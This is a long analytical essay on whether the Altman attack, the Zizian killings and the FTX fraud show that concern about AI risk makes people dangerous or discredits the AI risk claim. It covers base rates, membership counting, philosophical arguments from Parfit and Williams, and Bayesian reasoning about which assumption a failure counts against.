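Altman responded to the attack by asking people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". At first he linked it to a critical New Yorker profile, which was mostly about his own conduct. Jordyn Abrams more plausibly blamed extremist attacks on an increasingly dangerous narrative about AI. Few people would kill to prevent job losses, but many think force is justified against someone who is about to kill their children. If people are told that AI executives are in effect about to kill their children, a few may conclude that they should attack an executive.

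Someone who believes the warning might consider violence, but the warning alone doesn't imply that they should commit it. To reach that conclusion, they would also have to believe that an attack would lower the risk, that no lawful action would work as well, and that killing for this purpose is permissible. Moreno-Gama's Warrior supplies the premise that such killing is permissible. The Zizians' rule about threats doesn't depend on any of these premises, because it calls for escalation whatever is at stake.

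The premise that an attack would lower the risk is probably false. OpenAI would replace a murdered chief executive, and its competitors would carry on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has a 1 percent chance of slowing AI enough to cut the risk of extinction by 0.5 percentage points, and a 20 percent chance of discrediting lawful campaigners enough to raise it by 0.1 points. The expected change in the risk is

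0.01 × (−0.5) + 0.20 × 0.1 = +0.015 percentage points

With eight billion lives at stake, that is 1.2 million expected deaths. If these numbers are right, the more someone fears extinction, the more reason they have not to attack Altman.

This calculation is a weak safeguard, though. Someone desperate or ill can put in different numbers, and anyone who refrains from murder only because it would fail may change her mind if she hears of a plan that might succeed. Brennan suggests that rationalists talk more about "ethical injunctions", rules against doing certain things even when a person has a really good argument for doing them. Such a rule would also have given Bankman-Fried a reason not to use his customers' deposits.

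Nearly all prominent advocates say they accept a rule of this kind. PauseAI said that violence against anyone was "antithetical to everything we stand for". On the day of the attack, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about AI, condemned violence and intimidation. Condemning violence is easy, so believers' actions are better evidence. Coxon and O'Callahan resigned, and 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter.

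Yudkowsky's position is the most awkward for the defenders. In a 2023 essay for TIME, he argued that governments should agree to stop training the most powerful systems and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He has said that he opposes violence by individuals and thinks it would not work. Most people distinguish police from vigilantes, and the same distinction separates a state enforcing a treaty from a man with a firebomb. Still, a frightened reader could easily remember the airstrike but forget that it was meant to enforce a treaty.

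PauseAI replied, according to The Decoder, that people with legitimate fears are more likely to act alone when they have no peaceful way to be heard. That may be true in general, but Moreno-Gama had access to PauseAI's forum for two years and allegedly attacked Altman's home anyway. Still, if the warnings are true, silence would deprive the public of the chance to press for protection by lawful means. People who warn about the risk can at least describe it as they see it without suggesting, as "A Eulogy for Man" does, that a few men at the top have already decided everyone's fate.

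## Base rates, visibility and selection in counting scandals

Critics usually list several cases, most often FTX, the Zizians, Leverage Research and the attack on Altman's house. A long list suggests that people who worry about AI misbehave unusually often. But one person Brennan interviewed speculated that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, just "more interestingly dysfunctional". A killing makes a more interesting story when the killer had a theory about threats than when the killer was drunk.

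A list can't settle this disagreement, because four murders in a year would be a catastrophe in a village of 400 people and a miracle in a city of four million. To judge whether a list is long, a reader has to know how many people could have appeared on it, over how many years, and how often similar people do the same things:

rate = offenders / (people × years)

relative rate = rate in the community / rate in the reference class

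The reference class is the group whose rate serves as the baseline, and most of the argument is about which group to choose.

### One fraud among ten billion people

In *Thoughts on EA, post-FTX*, Carey (2023), who has been around effective altruism for about 15 years, gave one of the longer lists of the movement's scandals. Besides the FTX fraud, he listed two people with a history of sexual harassment, three more cases of cryptocurrency crime, an aggressive publicity campaign by a group called Intentional Insights, and Leverage's partial takeover of the Centre for Effective Altruism. He gave no figure for how many such incidents a movement of that size should expect.

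In the discussion that followed he did offer a comparison. Effective altruists are about 10,000 of the world's people, whom he rounded up to ten billion, and they account for roughly one of the ten worst frauds in history. Dividing their share of the frauds by their share of the population gives

0.1 / 0.000001 = 100,000

One reader replied that the reasoning must have gone wrong somewhere if it produced a number like that. It had, mainly because hardly any of the ten billion could commit a fraud of that size. A farmer in Malawi doesn't hold other people's billions. If, to invent some figures, only 1,000 people have ever controlled a financial firm large enough for such a fraud, and two of them were effective altruists, the same method gives

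0.1 / 0.002 = 50

That ratio is still high, but it depends entirely on one event. If FTX had survived the crash of 2022, its fraud might still be secret, and the ratio would then be zero.

### Billionaires who promise to give

After the collapse, Ben West, an effective altruist, looked for a more suitable reference class and chose the signatories of the Giving Pledge. They are mostly billionaires, they have promised to give away most of their money, and few of them are connected with effective altruism. He and Gina Stuessy searched the internet for each name together with "lawsuit" or "crime" and read the person's Wikipedia page. They stopped after 115 of the 232 signatories because the work took too long.

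They found that 25 percent had been accused of financial misconduct and 10 percent had been convicted or found liable. Four percent had spent at least a day in prison. When sexual and other misconduct is included, 41 percent had faced at least one substantial allegation. West excluded the financier Michael Milken, who went to prison for securities crimes, from these percentages because he had learned about Milken during earlier research. This was right, because adding people already known to be criminals would have inflated the rate.

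A lawyer who commented on the study objected strongly to the 10 percent figure, which West had at first labelled "convicted". It included civil judgments, which require much less proof than a criminal conviction and often concern conduct that isn't a crime. West had explained this in a footnote and agreed that it belonged in the main text. The lawyer also pointed out that about 8 percent of American adults have a felony conviction and about 5 percent go to prison at some point, so the billionaires might be more law-abiding than average.

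That comparison has its own problems, since most felons are not rich and most of their crimes are not financial. Other readers asked for a matched group, such as the world's hundred richest people, whether or not they had signed the pledge. Without such a group, the study can't show whether generous billionaires offend more or less than stingy ones. West replied that he mainly wanted the base rate, meaning how common misconduct is in the group before we know anything about a particular member.

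The base rate is uncertain. Ten percent of 115 is about 12 people, so even if the half of the alphabet that West covered were a random sample, the true figure could easily be from 6 to 17 percent. Many entries on the pledge's list are couples, so it isn't clear whether the rate applies to people or to households. West also found that punishment was a poor guide to how badly someone had behaved; for example, one of the longest prison sentences in his data went to a Norwegian businessman for an illegal yacht licence.

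### Start-ups from Y Combinator

West had earlier made a rougher estimate for companies backed by Y Combinator, an American firm that funds and trains new start-ups. Of its 3,951 companies, he found five that had closed or suffered substantially because of alleged fraud, or about 0.1 percent. But few people bother to expose a fraud at a company nobody has heard of. Three of the five had been worth more than $100 million, and he guessed that about 400 Y Combinator companies had reached that value:

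3 / 400 = 0.75%

He allowed for cases he had missed and concluded that 1 to 2 percent of these larger companies had faced serious allegations of fraud.

Age, regulatory scrutiny and counting method could all contribute to the gap between this and the Giving Pledge figures, so the gap doesn't show that philanthropy attracts crooks. The signatories are older and have had decades to get into trouble, and many run public companies, which regulators watch more closely. West also counted people in one study and companies in the other, and a search for frauds at a company wouldn't turn up its founder's earlier tax case.

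### Six donors

A forecast published in August 2022, three months before FTX collapsed, counted five or six billionaires among effective altruists: Moskovitz, his wife Cari Tuna, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried, Gary Wang and one donor whose name was not public. If each of n donors independently has a probability r of being an offender, then

P(at least one offender) = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With n = 6, West's rates give the following results.

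| Rate used | r | Chance of at least one offender among six |
|---|---|---|
| Giving Pledge signatories convicted of financial misconduct or found liable | 10% | 47% |
| Giving Pledge signatories who spent a day or more in prison | 4% | 22% |
| Large Y Combinator companies facing serious fraud allegations | 1–2% | 6–11% |

At the first of these rates, there is about a 50% chance that a movement with six billionaire donors has at least one offender among them. At the last rate, the chance is fairly low.

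But the six were not independent. Bankman-Fried and Wang made their money at the same company and committed the same fraud, and Moskovitz and Tuna share a fortune. Counting four fortunes instead of six people lowers the chances to 34 percent, 15 percent and 4 to 8 percent. The list may also have been too short. Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency billionaire who had supported effective altruist causes, pleaded guilty in 2022 to breaking an American banking law, and Trump later pardoned him.

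The time span matters too. A commenter on West's study suggested counting scandals per donor-year. If a tenth of a movement's donors have had a scandal and they have been rich for 20 years on average, the risk is 0.1 / 20, or 0.5 percent per donor each year. Effective altruism's donors had been its donors for a much shorter time. Six donors with an assumed average of five years each make 30 donor-years, and the chance of at least one scandal would be

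1 − 0.995³⁰ = 14%

The commenter thought the movement's risk might be about ten times that of other charitable causes, probably because its donors were young and several had made their money in cryptocurrency. However, the commenter said the sample was too small to be sure.

These figures don't estimate the probability of another FTX, because they include much smaller offences. The 4 percent includes a case about a yacht licence, and the 10 percent includes a civil judgment. The worst of the Y Combinator cases closed a company, but none involved losses close to the $8 billion that FTX's customers lost. To estimate the chance of a fraud that size, we would need to know how many billionaires have stolen billions from the public. If the answer were five out of 3,000, which is only a guess, the chance of finding one among six would be about 1 percent. West's studies therefore support the conclusion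 that a movement which takes money from several billionaires should expect one of them to turn out to have broken the law, but not that FTX was ordinary bad luck.

Even the 1 percent can mislead, because people began asking how often effective altruists commit fraud after one of them had stolen billions, not after picking the group at random. Fraudsters also belong to churches, parties, universities and clubs. If a hundred such groups each had an independent 1 percent chance of producing a fraudster, there would be a 63 percent chance that at least one of them did.

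### Four killings and an unknown number of people

The same calculation is harder for violence, because the size of the community is less certain than the number of its billionaires. The most recent figures come from *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026), in which staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism sorted the people who used its programmes in 2025 by how involved they were. About 58,000 were "exploring" effective altruism, which could mean only reading three pages of its website. About 10,000 were actively involved, for instance by attending a regional conference, and 4,900 were starting to base substantial decisions on effective altruism's ideas. About 2,700 recent users of the programmes held jobs that the Centre considers high-impact.

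The Zizians came out of the rationalist community, which doesn't keep membership figures. One proxy is the readership of Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports that 5,975 people answered that year's survey. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* treats readers of the blog or LessWrong as "a reasonable approximation" of the rationalist community. Some of those readers have probably never met another rationalist, and many others didn't fill in the survey.

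The number of offences is also disputed. Read Max's *The Zizians and the Rationalist death* describes the Zizians as a cult implicated in "at least six murders", whereas Brennan writes of six violent deaths. Two of the dead were Zizians, and members or associates of the group allegedly killed the other four people. The rates below assume that all four allegations are correct and that each population stayed the same size from 2022 to 2026.

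| Population used | People | Killings per 100,000 people a year | Without the Zizians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists in high-impact jobs | 2,700 | 30 | 0 |
| Readers who answered Alexander's survey | 5,975 | 13 | 0 |
| People actively involved in effective altruism | 10,000 | 8 | 0 |
| People exploring effective altruism | 58,000 | 1.4 | 0 |

The United States had roughly six homicides a year per 100,000 people in this period. The community's rate was either five times the national rate or less than a quarter of it, depending on which row a writer picks. The national rate is also too lenient a comparison, because university graduates with professional jobs kill far less often than Americans in general. If such graduates commit one killing per 100,000 people a year, which is a guess, the rate among the 10,000 actively involved would be eight times that of their peers.

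But the last column shows that we can infer little about a typical member from any of these rates. One group accounts for the whole total, and the seven defendants make up 0.07 percent of a community of 10,000. The killings may also not have been independent, since someone may have killed Lind to silence a witness. The four deaths are statistically closer to one event than to four. For an event seen once, the usual 95 percent range for the number expected in a similar period is about 0.03 to 5.6. The top is about 200 times the bottom, so the true rate could be trivial or alarming.

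The attack on Altman's home adds nothing to a count of killings, because nobody was hurt. Including it would require also counting attempted arson and attempted murder in the comparison group.

The small group might be a better unit to count. Brennan thinks the rationalist community has produced perhaps half a dozen with very strange beliefs, and that some of these groups did no harm beyond holding bad opinions. One violent group out of about six is not enough to conclude that rationalist groups are unusually prone to violence, because nobody knows how many communal houses, start-ups and reading circles rationalists have formed, or how many such groups elsewhere end in violence.

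### Which scandals become known

So far the counts have assumed that people hear about every scandal, or at least about the same share in every group. In fact

apparent relative rate = true relative rate × (share of the community's scandals that become known / share of the reference class's that do)

If rationalist groups and workplaces are equally likely to be abusive, but half of the abusive rationalist groups get into the news compared with one in twenty abusive workplaces, rationalist groups will appear ten times as likely to be abusive.

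Reporters are drawn to misconduct with strange motives, so a magazine is more likely to run a feature on researchers who fight each other with occult rituals than on an office manager who bullies his staff. Critics often attack billionaire philanthropy, but West found hardly any criticism that mentioned crimes by signatories of the Giving Pledge, even though two fifths of those he checked had faced serious allegations. Part of the reason may be that the public doesn't associate the Pledge with a typical signatory the way it associated effective altruism with Bankman-Fried. Still, if reporters had investigated the signatories as thoroughly as they investigated effective altruists after 2022, the public might have a different idea of which group is prone to scandal.

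Self-scrutiny also makes a community look worse. Carey, West and Brennan were all writing about movements they belonged to. The Centre for Effective Altruism keeps a public page of its own mistakes, where it describes its dealings with Leverage. One commenter on Carey's post argued that effective altruists had helped remove bad actors from the animal rights movement by making grants depend on how organisations treat their staff. Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities, checks their harassment policies and surveys their employees. A movement that asks such questions will find more misconduct than one that doesn't, even though it may have less.

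Concealment lowers the count. Leverage's research groups kept their work secret even from each other, so the healthier groups couldn't see what was going wrong in the others. Brennan left several groups unnamed to protect people's privacy. In the discussion of his post, Carey said that some effective altruists had known but not disclosed that Bankman-Fried was less frugal than he pretended and was dating the head of his supposedly separate trading firm. Another effective altruist answered that this information looks important only in hindsight. The public heard about it after the collapse. Rich people can also settle claims quietly. About 7 percent of the Giving Pledge signatories whom West checked had faced accusations of sexual misconduct, and he couldn't find one who had admitted guilt.

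Press attention and self-scrutiny make the list of known scandals too long compared with other groups' lists, and secrecy makes it too short. Nobody has measured how large these effects are in either movement. I expect attention to matter most for the Zizians, since a killing is hard to hide, and secrecy to matter most for harassment.

### Who counts as a member

Neither movement has an entrance exam or a way of expelling people, so both defenders and critics can redraw the boundary after a crime.

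Defenders lower the count by saying that the offender was never really one of them. They argue that a true effective altruist wouldn't steal, so Bankman-Fried, who stole, was not one. By that rule the movement's fraud rate is always zero, whatever its members do. The August 2022 forecast is a good reply, because it included Bankman-Fried and Wang among effective altruist billionaires when doing so was flattering. The Giving Pledge similarly changed its own records, quietly removing Bankman-Fried from its list after prosecutors charged him. He is therefore missing from West's data, and counting offenders on the current list gives a rate that is too low.

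Some effective altruists told Carey that they had mainly been Bankman-Fried's victims. One of them compared the movement to a man who lends a friend his car and later learns that the friend used it in a robbery. That may be fair about who is to blame, but Bankman-Fried still belongs in the count, because members of a movement can be victims of another member.

Critics, in contrast, draw the boundary too widely when they count anyone who ever posted on a relevant forum. The Stanford Review's standard was loose enough that an account on the effective altruism forum sufficed. A critic may use such a standard only if the denominator includes everyone else who meets it. Li and colleagues report that 11,419 people logged in to that forum in 2025, and many more must have done so since it opened. Only 1,798 read at least twenty posts that year and wrote something.

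Using one standard for offenders and another for members can create a scandal out of nothing. If a critic looks for offenders among all 58,000 people exploring effective altruism, and divides by the 2,700 in high-impact jobs, the rate comes out 21 times too high:

58,000 / 2,700 = 21

Scandals also change who is willing to be counted as a member of a movement. After the collapse, the August forecaster thought it more likely that wealthy donors would stay anonymous or distance themselves from the movement. If a thousand honest people stop calling themselves effective altruists, the movement's crime rate rises without any new crimes.

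The remedy is to decide who belongs to a group using records made before the offence, and to apply the same rule to people who committed no offence. By any sensible rule of this kind, Bankman-Fried was an effective altruist, and Moreno-Gama counts against PauseAI only if everyone else on its public forum is also treated as a member.

### A study that could settle it

Researchers could test whether effective altruists or rationalists offend more often than similar people. They would start from old lists, such as registrations for the movement's main conferences, so that nobody could add or remove names based on what happened later. They would compare these people with a group of the same age, sex, education and country, perhaps people who attended conferences for start-ups or environmental campaigners in the same years. For both groups, they would search court records instead of newspapers,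 over the same number of years, and record convictions and civil judgments separately. The people classifying the offences should not know which group a case came from, and the researchers should settle all definitions before they search.

Researchers should report results both with and without adjusting for wealth and occupation. Comparing effective altruists who run cryptocurrency companies with other people who run them would remove the effect of working in an industry full of fraud. But if the movement encouraged some of them to enter that industry to earn money for good causes, the comparison would also hide part of the movement's influence.

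For ordinary crime the study is feasible. If p₁ and p₂ are the proportions of offenders in the two groups, a standard formula gives the number of people needed in each for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The researchers would need about 2,300 people in each group to distinguish a 2 percent rate of serious convictions over ten years from a 1 percent rate. The Centre for Effective Altruism had 2,943 different people at its main conferences in 2025 alone, so a few years of old attendee lists might well be enough. Much harassment never reaches a court, so measuring it would require an anonymous survey that asked both groups the same questions.

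Killings are too rare for this method. To distinguish a rate of two killers per 100,000 people a year from a rate of one, again over ten years, the researchers would need about 235,000 people in each group, more than twenty times the number actively involved in effective altruism.

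## Whether a worldview that produces reckless action deserves lower credence

Nobody has yet counted offenders well enough to show whether concern about AI makes people more dangerous. Some critics think they can skip the counting. They believe that anyone who takes the worldview seriously (the AI risk claim, the priority claim and a view about how to act on them) will sooner or later do something reckless, and that this is a reason to doubt all of it. Their recklessness argument goes like this:

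1. The worldview regularly leads the people who hold it to act recklessly.
2. Views that regularly lead people to act recklessly are mistaken more often than other views.
3. So the worldview deserves less credence, meaning that people should be less confident that it is true.
4. The AI risk claim is part of the worldview.
5. So the AI risk claim deserves less credence too.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *FTX*, an essay written as the exchange collapsed, is a blunt example of premise 1. It presents Bankman-Fried as effective altruism's Frankenstein's monster, a man who "embodies the hardcore ideals of EA". Carmichael (2023), in *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, describes how those ideals might encourage recklessness. Someone who chooses by expected value often has to estimate the probabilities herself, and can make a reckless plan look good by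 focusing on the gains and neglecting the losses. Carmichael also reports the reply that if Bankman-Fried had asked the movement's leaders whether to keep making huge bets until he was either ruined or a trillionaire, they would have begged him not to bankrupt their institutions.

Premise 1 is therefore plausible mainly for a version of the worldview in which people should maximize expected good even when that means breaking rules. Bankman-Fried apparently held that version, but most of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey have given no sign of holding it. An argument based on that version can discredit it at most, and not other versions of the worldview.

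### A true alarm and a stampede

Suppose a fire breaks out in a crowded theatre. Everyone runs for the same narrow door, and several people die in the crush. The crowd's worldview was that the building was on fire, that getting out mattered more than anything else, and that pushing was acceptable. A woman in the street who hears about the crush learns that something in this worldview was badly wrong, but she has no reason to become less confident that the theatre is on fire. She might even become more confident, since people push harder when they can smell smoke.

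Real crowds have stampeded both with and without a fire. About 600 people died in a fire at the Iroquois Theatre in Chicago in 1903, many of them in the crush at exits that wouldn't open. Ten years later, someone shouted "fire" at a Christmas party for the families of striking miners in Calumet, Michigan. There was no fire, but 73 people died on the stairs. To defend premise 2 for alarms, a critic would have to show that false alarms cause more stampedes than true ones.

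Premise 2 may still be true of worldviews in general. People usually take drastic action because they think the stakes are enormous, and everyone who has announced that the world was about to end has so far been wrong. But someone who knows that a warning is about extinction can take that record into account before any believer acts recklessly. The recklessness then adds very little evidence against the warning, because it mostly shows that believers think the stakes are enormous, which that person already knew.

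The results of acting on a factual belief can be good evidence about it when the belief implies something about those results. If hikers who follow a map keep walking into a lake where the map shows a path, the map is wrong. If they get drunk and fight each other, the map may still be accurate, because it implies nothing about how hikers behave. The AI risk claim implies something about what AI systems may do, so years of capable systems that never slipped out of control would count against it, but it implies nothing about whether a cryptocurrency exchange will keep its customers' deposits safe.

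The step from 3 to 5 fails even if premises 1 and 2 are true. It is an instance of the fallacy of division, the assumption that whatever is true of a whole is true of each of its parts. The crowd's worldview was mistaken as a whole because it was wrong about pushing, but it was still right about the fire.

### The appeal to consequences

A critic could argue, without referring to worldviews, that belief in AI risk does harm, so people should doubt that AI is dangerous. This argument is an appeal to consequences, the fallacy of treating a factual claim as false because its truth, or people's belief in it, would have bad results.

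Imagine that many people who learn that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, a fatal brain disorder, go on to gamble away their savings. Their gambling would be a reason for clinics to break the news gently and offer counselling, as many do, but it would not make the blood test less accurate. Good behavior is likewise not evidence for the belief that inspired it. Mike Blume got out of bed and learned to program because he thought the future depended on it, but his career is not evidence that AI might kill everyone.

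Using consequences to decide what to say, or how to say it, is not a fallacy. A newspaper editor who believes every word of a warning about AI could cut a sentence that names an executive's street without changing her estimate of the danger.

### Whether bad results count against a moral theory

A view about how people should act is harder to assess, because nobody can check it by measurement. Many philosophers test moral theories against considered judgments, which people make calmly and still hold after reflection. If a theory implies that Bankman-Fried was right to spend his customers' deposits, and a person remains sure that he was wrong, she has a reason to reject or amend the theory. She could have done so before FTX collapsed, because the theory would have implied the same thing about an imaginary exchange. But a real theft may make her notice the implication and take it more seriously.

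A utilitarian can reply that utilitarianism never justified the theft, because it was a terrible bet. Parfit (1984) makes a similar argument in *Reasons and Persons* about the theory that each person should do whatever is best for himself. He imagines that he steals whenever he thinks he won't be caught, and is often wrong. He would have been better off being honest, but he blames his own incompetence rather than the theory.

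Parfit is more interested in cases where nobody makes a mistake. He describes consequentialism, whose best-known form is utilitarianism, as the view that everyone should try to make outcomes as good as possible. He argues that if everyone were always disposed to do this, outcomes might well be worse. People would neglect their families and the work they love, which give them most of their happiness. They would also deceive themselves, because a person who wants someone dead easily believes the death would improve the world. So a consequentialist should try to acquire other motives, including a strong reluctance to kill even when killing seems to be for the best.

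She might even do more good by believing a different moral theory. Parfit calls a theory "self-effacing" if it directs everyone to stop believing it, and he denies that this would show it to be false. In one of his examples, the best moral theory forbids deception and coercion, but Satan makes everyone who believes it more deceitful and coercive. It would be better if nobody believed the theory, but only because of Satan's interference, so the theory could still be correct. Parfit concludes that bad effects count against a theory only if they have the right cause. They might refute it if people produce them by doing exactly what the theory requires.

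Useful beliefs needn't be true either. Parfit imagines that he is a slave on a desert island, where his master has a bomb and always carries out his threats. Parfit frees himself by making himself believe that ignoring threats is always rational, so that his master can see he is unable to give in. One day the master forgets this and threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. Parfit refuses, and they die. Parfit thinks it was rational to acquire the belief but still irrational to die for a coconut. Rationalists who think a person should choose a general policy and stick to it would disagree, and the Zizians reportedly took a version of their view much further.

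Parfit's defence of consequentialism has a weak point that matters for AI. He says the reluctance to kill should give way when killing would make the outcome very much better, and that similar but weaker limits apply to deception and coercion. For someone who thinks she is preventing extinction, almost any crime that seems likely to help meets this condition, so the safeguard is weakest for the people critics are most worried about.

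### Williams and the need for secrecy

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that a moral theory people have to hide had a much more serious problem than Parfit allowed. His half of *Utilitarianism For and Against*, a 1973 exchange with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart, starts from Smart's view that people should praise and blame whatever it is useful to praise and blame. Williams objects that blame works only if the person blamed believes it is fair, and that it stops working if she discovers that her critics care only about its effects. The practice therefore depends on most people not knowing what it really is.

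Williams gave the name "Government House" consequentialism, after the residences of colonial governors, to a theory that only a few enlightened people are allowed to believe. Parfit accepts that such a conclusion is unwelcome, but he doesn't think that makes it false. He also sees a use for a small group who keep the true theory, along with proof of how everyone else came to believe a false one. If the popular morality threatened to cause a disaster, such as a nuclear war, they could reveal their proof. Parfit says these people need no special status, but they look a little like the vanguard with special insight that Sankar thinks he sees in effective altruism.

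Williams also argues that utilitarians are bad at stopping a conflict. A utilitarian must take the least bad action that will prevent the worst outcome. An opponent who knows this can raise the stakes, and the utilitarian must then respond again. Each response is justified at the time, but together they lead to disaster. Williams concludes that people need a deep reluctance to do whatever is necessary to prevent the worst, even when holding back may have very bad consequences.

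Two AI companies that each think the other is careless could easily get into this position. Suppose each believes that its rival winning would raise the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points, while skipping one safety test to catch up would raise it by one. Skipping the test looks worthwhile every time. After ten skipped tests, the risk is ten points higher and neither company is ahead. In this case, their recklessness gives outsiders a reason to raise their estimate of the danger from AI.

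Parfit admits that whether being self-effacing refutes a moral theory depends on what morality is, a question he leaves open. If a moral theory can simply be true, it can be true even though nobody should believe it. If people construct morality together, they may require that everyone be able to accept a theory and acknowledge it openly, a condition John Rawls called publicity. Someone choosing a rule to live by has less need to settle the question, because a rule that does harm whenever people try to follow it is a bad guide either way. Publicity has no bearing on the claim about AI risk, because whether a machine can escape human control doesn't depend on what people agree to accept.

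### Which assumption takes the blame

When a plan based on several assumptions fails, each assumption should lose some credence, but rarely the same amount. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group of people act on the worldview, and that they can expect good results only if three things are true:

- the AI risk claim is correct (probability 0.9)
- their decision rule is sound (0.5)
- they are competent (0.5)

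If these are independent, the probability that all three hold is

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225

Suppose also that the group has a 0.1 chance of failing badly if all three hold, and a 0.5 chance otherwise. The overall probability of failure is

0.225 × 0.1 + 0.775 × 0.5 = 0.41

If the AI risk claim is correct, the other two assumptions both hold with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the chance of failure is

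0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.40

That is hardly different from 0.41, which is why a failure says so little about AI:

P(AI risk claim | failure) = 0.9 × 0.40 / 0.41 = 0.88

If the decision rule is sound, the other two hold with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the same steps give

chance of failure = 0.45 × 0.1 + 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.32

P(decision rule | failure) = 0.5 × 0.32 / 0.41 = 0.39

The probability that the group is competent also falls to 0.39. The probability that the whole worldview is right and the group is competent falls by about three quarters, from 0.225 to about 0.055. A critic could therefore be correct that a disaster is devastating for this combination, even though the probability of the AI risk claim alone falls by only two percentage points.

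More failures of the same kind would hardly change this, because even an endless series of them could show only that at least one of the three assumptions is false. Credence in the AI risk claim would then be 0.87 (0.675 / 0.775), and credence in the decision rule would be 0.35.

The result depends heavily on the starting probabilities. A sceptic who gives all three assumptions a probability of 0.5 should lower each to 0.44 after a failure. She and a believer can therefore reason equally well about the same disaster and still disagree about how much it counts against the AI risk claim. The assumption people trust most is usually the right one to keep, but not always. When Uranus strayed from the orbit Newton's laws predicted, astronomers trusted the laws, looked for an unknown planet pulling on it, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed too, some of them looked for another planet, but there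 wasn't one, and Newton's theory turned out to be wrong.

The example also favors critics by treating the AI risk claim as relevant to whether the group fails. That is reasonable if the failure is a wasted grant, since money spent on making AI safe will achieve little if AI was never dangerous. It makes much less sense if the failure is a fraud. If the chance of fraud depends only on the decision rule and the people, credence in the AI risk claim stays at 0.9.

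A critic may object that the assumptions aren't independent, because the same people came up with the AI risk claim and the decision rule. Suppose the AI risk claim has a probability of 0.95 if the decision rule is sound and 0.85 if it is not. After a failure, the claim's probability is still 0.88. A much stronger connection would lower it further, but the critic would need evidence for one.

### Karnofsky and Todd on maximizing

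Some effective altruists also blamed the decision rule, one of them before FTX collapsed. In September 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then a co-head of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), warned that maximizing is dangerous. His reason, which Carmichael quotes, was that effective altruists are trying to maximize something they are "conceptually confused about" and can't reliably define or measure. Karnofsky wanted them to keep adding "pluralism and moderation", meaning they should take several moral views seriously and not push any of them to its limit.

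A small example shows why this could be good advice even for someone who cares only about results. A donor is unsure which of two moral views is right. An extreme plan scores 100 on the view she prefers and −100 on the other, and a moderate plan scores 70 on both. If she gives her preferred view a probability of 60 percent, the expected scores are

extreme plan: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−100) = 20

moderate plan: 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 70 = 70

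The extreme plan scores higher only if the donor is more than 85 percent sure of her preferred view. The example assumes that scores on two moral views are comparable, which many philosophers doubt. It also offers no protection against a donor who is very sure of herself. On that problem, Carmichael quotes Toby Ord, who thinks that even someone who is certain should stop short of the extreme, because she has to work with people who have different ideas about what is good.

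In 2022 Karnofsky was fairly reassuring about how well effective altruists avoided these dangers, but after the collapse he said he would now be less so. He had also long wanted to write a detailed case against the strictest kind of utilitarianism. He thought changing effective altruists' values would take an argument, not just a leader's request. His warning hardly affects the AI risk claim, because people who may disagree about what would be best for humanity would still recognise its extinction as a catastrophe.

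In early 2023 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, listed 22 ways the FTX collapse and other recent events had changed his mind. He stopped treating effective altruists as more trustworthy than average, and began assuming that more than one in a hundred of the people the movement attracts could be dangerous. He worried most about overconfident people who break important norms to act on their own unusual reasoning, since a radical worldview can encourage them or give them excuses. He thought people should avoid anything that seems clearly wrong by ordinary standards, even if they expect it to do a great deal of good.

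Todd did not become less worried about existential risk. He thought that personality, weak oversight and ordinary human failings explained the fraud better than ideas did, and that one man's actions are little evidence of whether a philosophical idea is right. 80,000 Hours had promoted Bankman-Fried, so Todd had an interest in concluding that its ideas were not to blame. But he was tempted to become a little less confident in his most unusual positions, which partly concedes step 3 of the recklessness argument.

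That temptation makes sense for any position he held mainly because other effective altruists did. For his other positions, he had already offered a better remedy when he noted that a person can hold radical opinions and still act cautiously. Someone who puts the probability of extinction from AI at 30 percent can keep honest accounts and obey the law without lowering that estimate.

Todd also distinguished between ideas that are true and ideas that are good to promote. He wanted the movement to broadcast fewer extreme views about maximizing, though he admitted that people can use almost any idea to excuse bad behaviour, so nobody could avoid spreading them all. The distinction is sound, but it comes close to the secrecy Williams objected to. If advocates quietly decided how much of the truth about AI the public could handle, readers would have to discount both their warnings and their reassurances.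 Advocates can avoid this by being open about the risk and about the limits on what anyone may do to reduce it.

### Long arguments that license harm

Brennan advises rationalists to trust a chain of reasoning less the longer and more abstract it is, and to be especially suspicious if it concludes that hurting people is acceptable or that one thing is so important that nothing else matters.

The advice about length rests partly on arithmetic. If each step of an argument has a 95 percent chance of being right, given that the earlier steps are right, a three-step argument has an 86 percent chance of being right throughout (0.95³), and a twelve-step argument has a 54 percent chance (0.95¹²). A person who finds each step convincing may not notice how much doubt has built up.

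Arguments that license harm need extra suspicion because, as Parfit observed, people deceive themselves about acts they want to commit. Suppose that only one in a hundred of the harmful plans people consider is really justified. A careful planner approves 90 percent of the justified plans, but also 10 percent of the others. The chance that a plan she has approved is justified is then

0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 0.08

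A person can be right nine times out of ten and still be wrong in most of the cases where she decides to do harm. Someone who maximizes expected value might go ahead anyway, if the benefit of being right seemed large enough to justify acting on an 8 percent chance. Brennan suggests that such a person follow rules that hold even against a really good argument for breaking them.

The advice about length also applies to some arguments for AI risk. In a 2021 report, Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy divided the case for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 into six steps. The first is that advanced AI will be feasible, the fifth is that humanity will permanently lose power to it, and the last is that this loss would be an existential catastrophe. He gave each step a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them:

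0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.05

Carlsmith's estimate of 5 percent, which he later raised to more than 10, already accounts for the length of the argument, so a reader who lowers it because the argument is long counts the length twice. She could fairly object that he left out a step or was too confident in one, but she should say which. He might also have missed other routes to the same catastrophe, which would make the estimate too low.

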